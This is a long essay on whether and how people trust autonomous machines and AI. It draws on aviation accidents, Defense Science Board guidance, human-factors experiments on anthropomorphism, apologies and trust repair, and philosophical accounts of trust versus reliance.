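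Shared goals are not always enough. In 2002 a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided over Germany although everyone involved wanted to keep them apart. The collision-avoidance systems on board told the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The air traffic controller did not know this and told the Tupolev to descend. The Boeing's crew followed its collision-avoidance system and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

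Poor interfaces hide what a machine is doing or make it easy to give the wrong command. At Nagoya, a pilot looking ahead could not see the stabiliser indicators, and the audible warning that the stabiliser was moving did not sound while the autopilot was on. Zacharias and colleagues' briefing also covers the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The crew entered 3.3 to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the computer was in a mode in which 3.3 meant 3,300 feet per minute.

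The Board suggests natural language as an improvement on pointing and clicking. Zacharias and colleagues also list the lack of speech, tone and facial expression as a barrier. However, they report an evaluation in which seated operators who made frequent inputs worked more efficiently with a mouse and keyboard than with speech or touch.

Without shared training, users never see how a machine behaves near its limits. The A300's manual warned that pushing against the autopilot could put the aircraft dangerously out of trim, but the FAA says that airlines and crews did not clearly understand how these autopilot functions worked. Reading a warning may be a poor substitute for practice. Zacharias and colleagues cite a review by McEwan and colleagues of 51 studies of human teams, which found that classroom lessons on teamwork did not improve performance but interactive workshops, simulations and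 reviews of real operations did. In 2019 Zacharias and colleagues thought that only simulation would work for teams of people and machines, because machines could not yet take part in discussions.

### Systems that keep learning

The strongest objection to the view that a good record is enough is that some machines keep learning in service. Their abilities and limits change, so the tests they have passed become out of date. The rule of three assumes that one failure rate applies to every trial. If a machine changes after each mission, 1,000 missions without a failure are the record of 1,000 slightly different machines, and the latest may be better or worse than the rest.

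A machine that keeps learning while in use can change without anyone deciding that it should, and two machines of the same model can become different because they learned from different situations. A neural network that is trained once and then frozen changes only when engineers update it, and they can test the new version before releasing it. Zacharias and colleagues say that Tesla passes on what one car learns to all the others. This keeps the cars alike, but a mistake that one car learns could spread in the same way. The Defense Science Board also warns that an enemy could stage misleading situations to "mis-train" a system.

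The Board suggests giving operators a training history for each machine, like the service record and rank of a human colleague. The history might show that a vehicle has driven for 400 hours in desert but never in snow. People and machines could also rehearse missions together, which would keep the operator's expectations up to date. Alternatively, commanders could restrict a machine to the behaviour it had learned before deployment.

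An officer can learn less from a machine's training history than from a soldier's service record. She has known many soldiers, so she knows roughly what one can do after two years as a driver, but she has no such basis for judging what a machine has gained from 400 hours in the desert. It may have learned nothing, or lost an ability it had before. A training history would be much more useful if it included recent test results. Freezing the machine's behaviour is the safest option, but the machine then can't adapt to an enemy who changes tactics.

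### Observability, predictability, directability and auditability

The Board wants autonomous systems to meet four requirements:

- **Observability:** people and other machines can see the relevant facts about what the system is doing.
- **Predictability:** the system gives enough advance indication for them to foresee what it will do.
- **Directability:** they can correct or stop it in time.
- **Auditability:** the system keeps a permanent, comprehensible record of the reasoning behind its actions.

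A system can meet some of these requirements and fail others. The A300 at Nagoya had poor observability, because the pilots could not easily see where the stabiliser was, and poor predictability, because they did not foresee that the autopilot would counteract their efforts. The pilots also could not direct it when they most needed to. In most modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms on the control column disconnected the autopilot, but not in the landing and go-around modes. The first officer also tried the electric trim switch, which had no effect while the autopilot was on.

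The aircraft did much better on auditability, because investigators could afterwards trace the stabiliser's position to a tenth of a degree. Earlier incidents, including one in 1985 from which the crew recovered, had already revealed the problem. In June 1993 Airbus offered a change that would have let a pilot disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet by applying force to the controls. Airbus classed the change as recommended, the authorities did not make it mandatory, and China Airlines put it off until later maintenance, so the knowledge gained from earlier failures did not protect this flight.

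A machine can be directable without explaining itself, since even a completely opaque machine can have a stop button. But an operator who can't see what the machine is doing won't know when to press the button.

### Four remedies

Zacharias and colleagues propose four "tenets of trust" for designers to work on from the start: cognitive congruence and transparency, situation awareness, human-systems integration, and joint teaming and training.

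Cognitive congruence is the degree to which a machine and a person represent and solve a problem in the same way. Transparency is the degree to which the person can follow the machine's reasoning and actions, even if she would have reasoned differently. Zacharias and colleagues put them under one heading, but a machine can have either without the other. A route planner that compares a million routes and then displays why it chose one is transparent, but it isn't congruent because a person wouldn't plan that way. If the planner instead copied an experienced dispatcher's method and displayed only the result, it would be congruent without being transparent.

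Experiments in air traffic control have tested the effect of congruence, the match between a machine's strategy and a person's, by itself. In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) gave 16 professional controllers advice on keeping aircraft apart. Some of the advice was a disguised replay of the controller's own earlier solution. Controllers accepted advice that matched their own strategy more often and responded to it faster. But they still rejected 25 percent of their own solutions when they thought a machine had produced them.

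To find out why, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested 14 more controllers, nine of them trainees, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. Ten solved the same conflict consistently all four times, and the others varied. Some of the earlier rejections may therefore have come from people who would have chosen differently on another day. In questionnaires, participants also viewed a human adviser more favourably than a machine. Matching the advice to the controller had only a small effect this time, but the groups were too small for a firm conclusion.

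Westin, Borst and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 34 controllers, reported in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They separately varied the advice's transparency and its congruence, meaning how closely it matched a controller's preferences. Congruence affected how often controllers accepted the advice. When advice was not tailored to their preferences, controllers responded better if it happened to keep the aircraft about as far apart as they liked.

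These experiments suggest that congruence can make people more willing to accept advice, but they do not show that it makes the advice better. It may even make a team less accurate. Zacharias and colleagues' briefing has a calculation that helps to show why. Suppose that a person is right 90 percent of the time, a machine is right 85 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them is right is

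1 − (1 − 0.90)(1 − 0.85) = 0.985

If the person and the machine can always tell which of them is right when they disagree, the team will be right 98.5 percent of the time. If the machine reasons so much like the person that it also makes every mistake she makes, the team can be right at most 90 percent of the time, no better than the person alone. Real teams will fall short of 98.5 percent, but a machine that reasons differently from the person can catch errors that a similar one would repeat. Making the machine transparent doesn't take away this advantage.

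The other three remedies are easier to tell apart. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Zacharias and colleagues want the machine to be aware of its own condition in this way, as well as of the world. Human-systems integration covers the design of displays and controls. In joint training, people and machines practice together, both when things go well and when something has failed.

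An invented mission shows what an operator could learn from each remedy. Ruth supervises an unmanned helicopter carrying blood that a field hospital needs by 15:00. The helicopter would arrive at 14:50 by the valley route and at 15:10 over the ridge. Partway up the valley, it turns towards the ridge. With only a map display, Ruth can see the new course and arrival time, and she must quickly decide whether to order the helicopter back.

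| Remedy | Design | What Ruth learns |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive congruence | The planner considers threats, weather and fuel in the order a pilot would | The turn probably means a threat, because the weather is clear and there is plenty of fuel |
| Transparency | The display gives the reason for the turn and the data behind it | One sensor picked up a radar signal in the valley at 14:31 |
| Situation awareness | The helicopter monitors its own systems and compares conditions with those of its tests | Its two navigation systems disagree by 600 metres, which is outside the tested range |
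| Human-systems integration | One alert shows the deadline and the available commands together | She has 90 seconds to decide and can tell the helicopter to hover while she checks |
| Teaming and training | Ruth has flown 20 simulated missions with the same software | In 6 of them it turned away from a harmless radar signal |

If Ruth knew only about the radar signal and the false alarms in training, she might well send the helicopter back up the valley. But the navigation systems also disagree, and someone may be interfering with the satellite signal, so she has good reason to make the helicopter hover while she asks for other reports from the valley. A record of 98 successful deliveries in 100 would not have helped her decide whether this turn was a mistake.

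The example assumes that the explanation is accurate and that the helicopter can detect its own problems, which designers would have to confirm by experiment. Zacharias and colleagues warn that displaying a machine's calculations may clutter the screen and make critical information harder to find. They also cite research in which people performed better when a machine avoided interrupting them at busy moments, however reliable the machine was.

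### Reasons to distrust and causes of distrust

In their briefing, Zacharias and colleagues say that trust between people can fail when someone lacks competence, dependability or another attribute of a proficient system. They treat the barriers on their list as additional ones that machines bring. This division is too sharp. Human colleagues also misunderstand each other's goals, communicate badly and work together without having trained together. They keep learning after they qualify, and experts often can't explain their judgements. The Nagoya investigators criticised how the two pilots divided their tasks and handed over control, problems unrelated to the autopilot's reasoning.

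Some of the problems are more specific to machines. An image classifier can mistake a turtle for a gun because of changes that nobody can see, an error a person is very unlikely to make. The DC-10's autopilot kept raising the nose when it was set to climb faster than the aircraft could manage, whereas a pilot would usually notice and object. A fleet of machines that share what they learn can all acquire the same bad habit overnight, which no group of people can do.

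Reasons for distrust differ from causes of it. A reason is a fact that makes the machine less likely to do what the user needs, while a cause lowers people's trust whether or not the machine is any worse. Conflicting goals and ignorance of its own limits are reasons to distrust a machine. Unfamiliar reasoning is mainly a cause, since a strange method can be more accurate than a familiar one, but it becomes a reason when a person has to supervise the machine and can't foresee its mistakes. Similarly, an inability to explain decisions doesn't make them worse, but it makes the bad ones harder to catch. A lack of shared training is a fact about the team, and it can lead people to trust the machine too much as easily as too little.

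The word "barrier" is misleading because in most of the accidents that Zacharias and colleagues describe, people trusted the machine too much. If the DC-10 had been able to report that it was about to stall, its crew would rightly have trusted the autopilot less at that moment. Both studies aim for calibrated trust, but they also aim to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, which could tempt designers to judge these remedies by how much they raise trust.

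The evidence has two other weaknesses. The aircraft in these accidents were automated and followed fixed rules, so the accidents show that poor communication is dangerous but are weaker evidence about machines that make their own plans. The studies also concentrate on what engineers can build. Konaev and colleagues found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI study trust itself. They argue that features such as transparency are necessary but not sufficient, because trust also depends on people's experience, personality and circumstances.

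### The objection to the idea of an autonomous system

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues argue that the term "autonomous system" is a misnomer. No machine or person can perform competently in every situation, and even a thermostat seems autonomous if its task is narrow enough. A Navy SEAL seems highly autonomous but depends on the rest of the team, which depends on the wider Navy. Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that autonomy describes how the machine, the work and the situation fit together, and is not a component that engineers can install.

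Bradshaw and colleagues separate two meanings of "autonomy": self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more on their own than they were allowed to. Because a failure would have been so costly, NASA did not fully trust the rovers to act alone and had a large team of engineers direct them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite, overtrust, is giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify.

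The Defense Science Board's definition already allows for part of this objection, but the objection still matters in practice because the label encourages people to ask whether they trust a system as a whole. Ruth only has to decide whether to let this helicopter choose its own route through this valley while its navigation systems give conflicting readings.

The Board took observability, predictability and directability from a paper on human-robot teamwork that Bradshaw co-wrote. Bradshaw and colleagues criticize "strong silent automation", which does its work without giving people the signals they need to coordinate with it. They argue that a more capable machine needs to communicate more, because people have to fit their own work around what it does. Their argument applies much more strongly to a pilot who shares the controls with an autopilot, or to an officer who may have to overrule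 a helicopter, than to a passenger in a driverless taxi.

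## The view that people trust machines as they trust people

Some researchers think people decide whether to trust machines using habits they formed over a lifetime of judging other people. This is mainly a claim about how people behave, not about whether they are right to do so, since a friendly voice can make people trust a machine more without making the machine any better.

The communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass popularized this view in *The Media Equation* (1996), where they argued that people respond to computers socially, much as they respond to one another. Later researchers call this idea "computers are social actors".

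Some of the evidence for this view is that people respond to a machine's manner and its apparent gender or personality, which need not affect how well it works. Lee and See report that software with phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tends to appeal to dominant people, while submissive people tend to prefer "Perhaps you should do this". *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes research in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices, and another study in which people approved more of medical robots that seemed female or extroverted and of security robots that seemed male or introverted.

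Lee and See describe an imaging study in which people's brains responded somewhat differently to human and computer partners. The participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or cheat. The orbital frontal cortex became active after cooperation with either a person or a computer that responded cooperatively, but the anteroventral striatum became active only when the partner was a person.

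These findings show that people respond to machines socially in some ways. They are weaker evidence about trust, since someone can like a program's manner without depending on it for anything important.

### Models borrowed from human relationships

Researchers who study trust in machines took many of their concepts from research on trust between people. In 1985 the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna proposed that trust in close relationships develops in three stages. It rests first on predictability (how well one partner can anticipate what the other will do), then on dependability, and finally on faith that the partner will be reliable in situations the couple has never faced. Muir suggested in 1987 that trust in machines develops in the same order.

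Mayer and colleagues, whose definition of trust came from management research, named three qualities that make someone seem trustworthy. Ability is skill at the task, integrity is keeping to principles that the person trusting them accepts, and benevolence is goodwill towards that person. Lee and See adapted both models to machines and called the three kinds of evidence performance, process and purpose. The last column of the table applies them to an invented example of a nurse, Nadia, who works with a robot that brings medicines from the hospital pharmacy.

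| Rempel and colleagues | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | What Nadia knows about the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Ability | Performance: what the machine does | It brought the right package on 490 of its last 500 trips |
| Dependability | Integrity | Process: how the machine works | It scans the barcode on every package before it leaves the pharmacy |
| Faith | Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers built it | They built it to carry sealed packages, not loose bottles |

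The comparison is weakest in the bottom row, because a benevolent colleague wants Nadia's patients to do well, while the robot wants nothing. Lee and See say only that it embodies its designers' intentions. Knowing those intentions is still useful, because Nadia can work out from them that she shouldn't put a loose bottle in the tray.

Muir's prediction about the order of the stages was wrong in at least some cases. When Muir and Moray tested it in 1996, operators who had read a description of a machine's purpose began with faith, and only later came to trust its dependability and predictability. Lee and See conclude that performance, process and purpose are kinds of evidence that can arrive in any order. A new machine often comes with a manual but no performance record, so people start from its purpose. Members of temporary teams likewise have to trust each other before they have any history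 together.

Lee and See also argue that trust is more stable when it has several bases than when it has one. Suppose the robot brings Nadia the wrong medicine. If she knows only its record, she can only count one more failure. If she also knows that it reads barcodes, she can check whether someone in the pharmacy put the wrong label on the package. If someone did, the robot is as reliable as before.

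### Human barriers to trust when one party is a machine

People hesitate to trust someone who is unfamiliar, may be incompetent or have bad motives, has unclear goals, communicates badly or has let them down before. Each of these barriers changes when the other party is a machine. Suppose Nadia's ward has both the robot and a new porter called Tom.

Nadia has never met Tom, but she knows roughly what a porter does and how the hospital chose him. Similarly, Lee and See note that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the profession. A machine has no profession, but a certificate or a well-known maker may partly serve the same purpose. Gossip also affects trust in machines. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but a rumour that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this. Relying on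 gossip often helps people judge a stranger, but here it gave them a false picture of the machine.

If Nadia doubts Tom's competence, she can learn a lot by watching him for a morning. Someone who can find his way through a crowded emergency department can almost certainly read a room number. She can't safely infer the same about the robot, because a machine may do something difficult very well and fail at something a child could do.

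Unlike Tom, the robot can't be lazy or dishonest, so doubts about its motives are doubts about the people who built or deployed it. Its maker might have exaggerated its reliability to win the contract, or the hospital might be using it to record how quickly nurses work. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, point out that robots are designed and deployed by institutions, which people may or may not trust. They say research on social robots has almost entirely ignored this kind of trust.

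An unclear goal is easier to correct with Tom than with the robot. If Nadia asks him to hurry, he understands that bringing the right medicine matters more than being on time, and he can ask if he is unsure. The robot pursues whatever goal its designers specified. If they specified speed but left out something Nadia takes for granted, she may not find out until a delivery goes wrong.

Human habits perhaps mislead people most in communication. Lee and See note that people judge trustworthiness partly from facial expressions and tone of voice. If Tom hesitates before he says "This is for bed six", Nadia will probably check the label. A recorded voice sounds equally sure whether the robot is right or wrong, unless its designers have linked the tone to some measure of uncertainty. Machines also give off signals that no person does. An operator quoted by Lee and See used to judge a boiler by its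 sounds, its smells and the colour of the fire, and felt uncomfortable when computerisation meant he could no longer do so.

After a failure, Tom may be ashamed and take more care, but the robot will make the same mistake in the same conditions until someone repairs it. Once an engineer has corrected the fault, the old failure is weak evidence about future deliveries. Nadia therefore needs to know whether the cause is still present, which matters more than the robot's apology.

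### The expectation that machines be perfect

Madhavan and Wiegmann compared the two kinds of trust in *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (2007). They found that people carry many social norms over to machines but start from different expectations. People know that human partners make mistakes but expect machines to be nearly perfect. A machine's error therefore surprises them more than a person's would, and they lose more trust in the machine. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* gives a similar account, in which the expectation also leads people to pay too much attention to a machine's errors.

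Researchers call this expectation the "perfect automation schema". *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire that divides it into high expectations of how machines will perform and an all-or-none belief that a machine either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. The two had little correlation, and only the all-or-none belief significantly predicted how much trust people lost after errors.

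This belief makes a single error reduce trust sharply. Suppose that when the robot was new, Nadia thought it was 90 percent likely to be perfect and 10 percent likely to be broken, and that a broken robot would get half its deliveries wrong. She would expect 95 correct deliveries in 100. After one wrong delivery, she would conclude that the robot was broken and expect only 50.

Now suppose she thought Tom was 90 percent likely to be a good porter, who gets 95 deliveries in 100 right, and 10 percent likely to be a poor one, who gets 50 right. She would expect 90.5 correct deliveries from him. After one mistake, the probability that he is a good porter is

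(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.47

and her estimate drops to about 71. Nadia reasons correctly from her beliefs in both cases, but it was a mistake to think that the robot had to be either perfect or broken.

Newer experiments cast doubt on how general the pattern is. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, ran three experiments on loan decisions, X-rays and industrial process control. Participants had support from an AI, another computer system or a person, and some saw that support fail once. They generally trusted human support more, whatever the task. Rieger, Manzey and colleagues have since described an *Imperfect Automation Schema*, in which people trust AI less than human experts throughout, but trust in both falls after a failure and slowly recovers in the same way.

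By contrast, Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, found that people initially trusted an AI adviser slightly more than human experts. They gave identical recommendations to 189 South Korean adults with experience of investment funds, attributing the advice either to certified experts with more than ten years' experience or to an AI adviser. Participants rated their trust in the AI at 4.79 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.44 for the experts.

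The stakes may also matter. Pearson and colleagues (2016) asked 126 people to choose the safest route for a military convoy when a person and an automated tool gave conflicting advice. Participants trusted the person more as the perceived risk increased, and trusted the tool less as the workload increased. Related experiments test whether people choose human forecasts over more accurate algorithmic ones after seeing an algorithm make mistakes.

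People do not necessarily start by expecting every machine to be perfect. Errors reduce trust in both machines and people, and the evidence that machines always lose more trust is inconsistent.

### Reciprocity and obligation

Trust between people often affects how the trusted person behaves. If Nadia trusts Tom with something valuable, he may take extra care because he doesn't want to disappoint her, or because he hopes she will do the same for him. Lee and See call this relationship symmetrical, since each party is aware of the other's behaviour, intentions and trust. By contrast, a robot will carry a package the same way whether or not Nadia trusts it.

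According to Wacquez and colleagues, a person who accepts someone's trust takes on a duty to honour it and not to exploit the other's vulnerability. The person who trusts has duties too, such as not constantly checking up on the other. Either can complain if the other falls short. A robot can't take on a duty, so it makes no sense to reproach it for neglecting one. Wacquez and colleagues add that a robot cannot betray anyone, so "trust" may not be the right word for people's attitude to it.

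Many robotics researchers reply that trust doesn't have to be mutual. Mayer and colleagues' definition requires only that one party be willing to be vulnerable to the other's actions, so Nadia can trust the robot even if it can't trust her. That is enough for a definition, but a practical difference remains, because people's willingness to trust one another depends partly on what the other person would lose by letting them down. Tom could lose his job or his reputation. If the robot fails, any similar penalty would have to fall on its maker or the hospital. The robot's lack of feelings also has an advantage, since being rude to it won't make it careless.

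Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan looked for the effects of this difference in an experiment that Lee and See describe. Participants ran a pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to another operator and others to an automatic controller, but the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust in either partner fell quickly when its performance declined, as the social view predicts. But participants who thought that others considered them untrustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed person, while this belief had no effect on delegation to the machine. Delegation was more closely related to trust in the partner when the partner was a machine.

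Lewandowsky and colleagues plausibly suggest that participants may have felt they shared responsibility with another operator but remained fully responsible for a machine. The pump's controller was identical in both cases, so the difference in behaviour must have come from what people believed about their partner. The experiment therefore supports the view that trust in machines falls after poor performance as trust in people does, but not the view that people delegate to both for all the same reasons.

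### Making machines more like people

If people trust machines through social habits, designers might increase trust by giving machines faces, names and human voices. *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea along with two qualities that matter for trust between people, competence and warmth, with warmth defined as good intentions towards the other person.

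In the first experiment, 155 people watched a video about a minute long of a robot playing a shell game. A player hid an object under one of three shells and shuffled them, and the robot guessed where it was. The robot was right three times out of four in some videos and once out of four in others. In half the conditions it was called Pepper, spoke and pointed, while in the rest it had no name and showed its answers on a tablet. The second experiment, with 157 people, varied the robot's warmth instead, by making its intentions more or less compatible with the player's.

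People trusted the competent robot more than the incompetent one, and the warm robot more than the cold one. The name, voice and gestures did not strengthen either effect. But the relationship between how competent and warm viewers found the robot and how trustworthy they found it varied with how human-like it seemed to them. The experimenters did not assign these perceptions of human-likeness, so this result is weaker evidence of cause and effect.

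The warmth result is the best evidence here for the social view, because a robot's apparent intentions affected trust even though it had no real ones. But the viewers had nothing at stake and never had to rely on the robot, so the experiments measured only how much they expected to trust it.

Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) measured behaviour in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*. They propose the Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model (HATEM), which treats trust as people's confidence that they can predict when a machine will fail. According to this model, a human-like feature helps people calibrate their trust only if it helps them predict failures.

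To test the theory, 98 students looked through a simulated submarine periscope at 96 images of ships and identified each ship's class and heading. An aid called SAM gave advice that was completely right for half the images. It was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. Some students saw SAM as a humanoid robot and others as a camera lens. SAM also had one of three voices:

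- **Monotone:** the voice never rose or fell.
- **Meaningless inflection:** the voice rose and fell at random, as if SAM were sometimes sure and sometimes unsure.
- **Meaningful inflection:** the voice fell when the advice was right and rose, as in a question, on whichever part was wrong.

Students rated both inflected voices as more human-like than the monotone, and the robot as more human-like than the lens. Only the meaningful voice improved their trust, the calibration of that trust and their confidence in the advice they accepted. The robot's appearance made no difference. Comparing the two inflected voices is especially informative because both sounded human but only one contained useful information.

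The experiment probably exaggerates what a real machine's voice could achieve. SAM's rising tone identified every error, and there were only two classes of ship, so a student who heard doubt about the class could choose the other one. Few real machines can detect their own errors so well. HATEM also implies that a warning light with the same information would improve calibration. If so, the human voice is a convenient way to present the information but has no special power to create trust.

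Other studies of human-likeness have had mixed results. Carter and colleagues describe an analysis of 25 older studies in which human-like faces explained only about 2 percent of the variation in people's trust, whether researchers measured attitudes or behaviour. In later work, young people trusted a medical app more if it showed a photograph of a young female doctor, but older people did not. Human-like features did not change how people used a bomb disposal robot, and people trusted one industrial robot less because its face distracted them. Carter and colleagues conclude that the effects are often small and usually appear in what people say rather than in what they do.

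This makes the choice of measure important. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between 2023 and mid-2025 and listed human-likeness among nine tested design features. It found the research fragmented and called for more agreement on all nine. In 24 of the studies, researchers measured trust only by asking people about it, and 12 did not define it. Studies like these could easily report that a friendly face increases trust when it has no effect on reliance.

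Mou, Ye and Ma (2026), in *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, had 132 students invest virtual coins in digital artworks on the advice of a chatbot called Tobi. Human operators secretly wrote Tobi's messages from a script. Tobi addressed some students as "friend" and others as "master". In the first round, students with the friendly version invested an average of 76 of their 100 coins, compared with 66 for the others, but they did not rate it as more trustworthy. Both versions had the same record, so the difference in investment came from manner alone. This supports the social view as a description of behaviour, and it also shows how a company could get people to take larger risks without giving better advice. Part of the difference may have arisen because some students disliked being called "master", not because others liked being called "friend".

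A robot's performance still seems to affect people's trust more than its manner does. According to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), an analysis of 69 studies with 7,769 participants found that performance was the strongest predictor of trust in a robot.

### Apologies, explanations and promises

Researchers have given machines many of the methods people customarily use to restore trust after a failure. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology: regret, explanation, acceptance of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise not to do it again and a request for forgiveness. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) raises the objection that a chatbot may not be able to apologise, because an apology requires beliefs and intentions. People might still respond to the chatbot's words as they would to a person's.

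In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tested how a robot's apology affected the trust of 30 students. The robot had four legs, an arm and a screen. In one task it fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in a store. In both tasks it first succeeded and displayed a happy face, then failed, displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each event.

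| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | Share of lost trust recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

After the robot's apology in the brick-fetching task, ratings of its warmth returned to the high 70s, but ratings of its competence recovered only to the low 60s. This is a sensible response, since the robot had shown that it could be polite but not that it could now do the task. However, every student received the apology, so there is no way to tell how much trust would have returned without it after a short wait.

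Han and Ko's second experiment did include such a comparison, for explanations. They gave 294 people investment advice over three rounds, and for some participants the second round's advice led to a loss. Some of them then read an explanation of the error's cause, the system's limits and how to treat its later advice. The single error reduced trust considerably, accounting for about 14 percent of the variation in the analysis. Explanations significantly helped trust recover, with some evidence that it rose above its original level.

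That last finding is a reason for caution. Information about a system's limits could help people use it better, but an adviser that loses money and then explains itself is no more accurate than it was before the loss. If people end up trusting it more than they did at first, they may be responding to the quality of the explanation rather than the advice.

Friendliness seems to help less with repairing trust than with first impressions. In Mou and colleagues' experiment, both versions of Tobi caused losses in the fourth and sixth rounds. After the first loss, ratings of the friendly version fell by 1.53 points out of 10, compared with 2.58 for the servant version, but the two groups cut their investments by similar amounts. Neither ratings nor investments recovered significantly faster in the friendly group, so the tests don't support Mou and colleagues' conclusion that a friendly chatbot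 makes repair easier.

Researchers also disagree about whether a machine should take the blame. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which apologies that accepted responsibility worked better than denials, and a denial was sometimes worse than no response. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation task in which the most effective explanation blamed outside circumstances. It also describes a simulated emergency in which people were more likely to follow a robot out of a building if it tried to repair trust during its failure than if it waited until afterwards. Experimenters usually write these statements in advance, so the results show which words people find persuasive. A designer who wants calibrated trust should have the machine give the true cause, even if a different explanation would restore more trust.

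People's beliefs about the machine may explain some of the disagreement. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) tested with 400 people whether the effect of a repair depends on what kind of mind they think a robot has. According to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, one of their results was that apologies work better if people think the robot can feel emotion. But in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Esterwood reports that people attributed less integrity to a human-like robot than to a machine-like one when the robot offered an apology, a denial or a promise.

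Apologies, denials, explanations and promises all work less well after repeated failures. Esterwood reports that after three failures, none of them fully restored people's belief in a robot's ability or integrity. Lower trust is appropriate if the robot is still failing. *WSM-Aware HRI* also cites evidence that a broken promise reduces trust more sharply than a failure after a simpler attempt at repair.

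People can rely on a person's promise partly because the person can try harder to keep it, but they can rely on a robot's promise only if somebody has dealt with the cause of the failure. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) used a message from a delivery robot explaining that a smudge on its cameras had caused a mistake and that a staff member had cleaned the lens. If that is true, people have a good reason to use the robot again, and the reason would be just as good if the message came from the staff member.

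## The view that machines can be relied on but not trusted

Some philosophers think people can rely on machines, often with good reason, but can trust only other people and perhaps organisations. On this view, people who respond warmly to a robot's apologies and promises still don't really trust it. The disagreement is partly about what "trust" means, since psychologists who define it as an expectation of help already allow for trust in machines. But it also affects who should answer for a machine's failures and what soldiers need to know about a weapon before they use it.

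### Betrayal and disappointment

Annette Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, distinguished trust from reliance with a story about Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were counting on his habits and not on any concern for them. Baier held that trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, which gives them an opportunity to harm you that you don't expect them to take.

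Reliance can continue after trust has gone. Baier imagines shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food at the local shop. They may have no choice but to keep buying there. They can rely on the new security guards to deter poisoners, even though they no longer trust their fellow customers.

Baier adds that people usually give discretion to those they trust. Parents leave many small decisions to a babysitter, but a babysitter who paints the nursery purple has gone beyond what they entrusted to him, even if he meant well. Autonomous machines are a harder case than clocks because people leave decisions to them too.

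Later philosophers mostly kept betrayal as the sign of trust but disagreed about what trust involves. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting any goodwill. Richard Holton connected trust with what he calls the participant stance, the attitude people take towards one another when they praise or blame each other and hold each other responsible. Someone who takes this stance towards a friend is ready to feel betrayed by that friend, but few people take it towards a machine such as a lift.

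On Katherine Hawley's account, to trust someone is to believe that they have committed themselves to doing something, and to rely on them to do it. Suppose John brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues may come to count on the sandwiches, but they can't reproach him if he brings none on Friday, because he never committed himself to bringing them. If he had promised them lunch, they could. Hawley also distinguishes not trusting someone from distrusting them. Until John makes a commitment, his colleagues have no reason to trust or distrust him about the sandwiches.

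A machine does not obviously qualify on any of these accounts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones, who wrote in 1996 that people can trust only things that have wills. Jones included firms and government bodies, and allowed that artificial agents might count, but thought that people could rely on machinery without being able to trust it.

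### Ryan's argument against trusting AI

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, used these ideas against the European Commission's expert group on AI. The group had said that AI technology itself should be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it. Ryan's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Trust, as opposed to reliance, requires a trustee that can act from goodwill or be responsible for keeping a commitment.
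2. AI has no feelings, so it cannot act from goodwill.
3. AI is not morally responsible for what it does, so it cannot be responsible for keeping a commitment.
4. People can therefore rely on AI but cannot properly trust it.
5. Calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people and firms that develop and use it.
6. People should therefore not call AI trustworthy.

To support premise 1, Ryan borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him fairly only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict that he will treat them fairly and rely on it, but if they know his reasons, they don't trust him. Ryan concludes that confidently predicting what someone will do from their record is only reliance, not trust.

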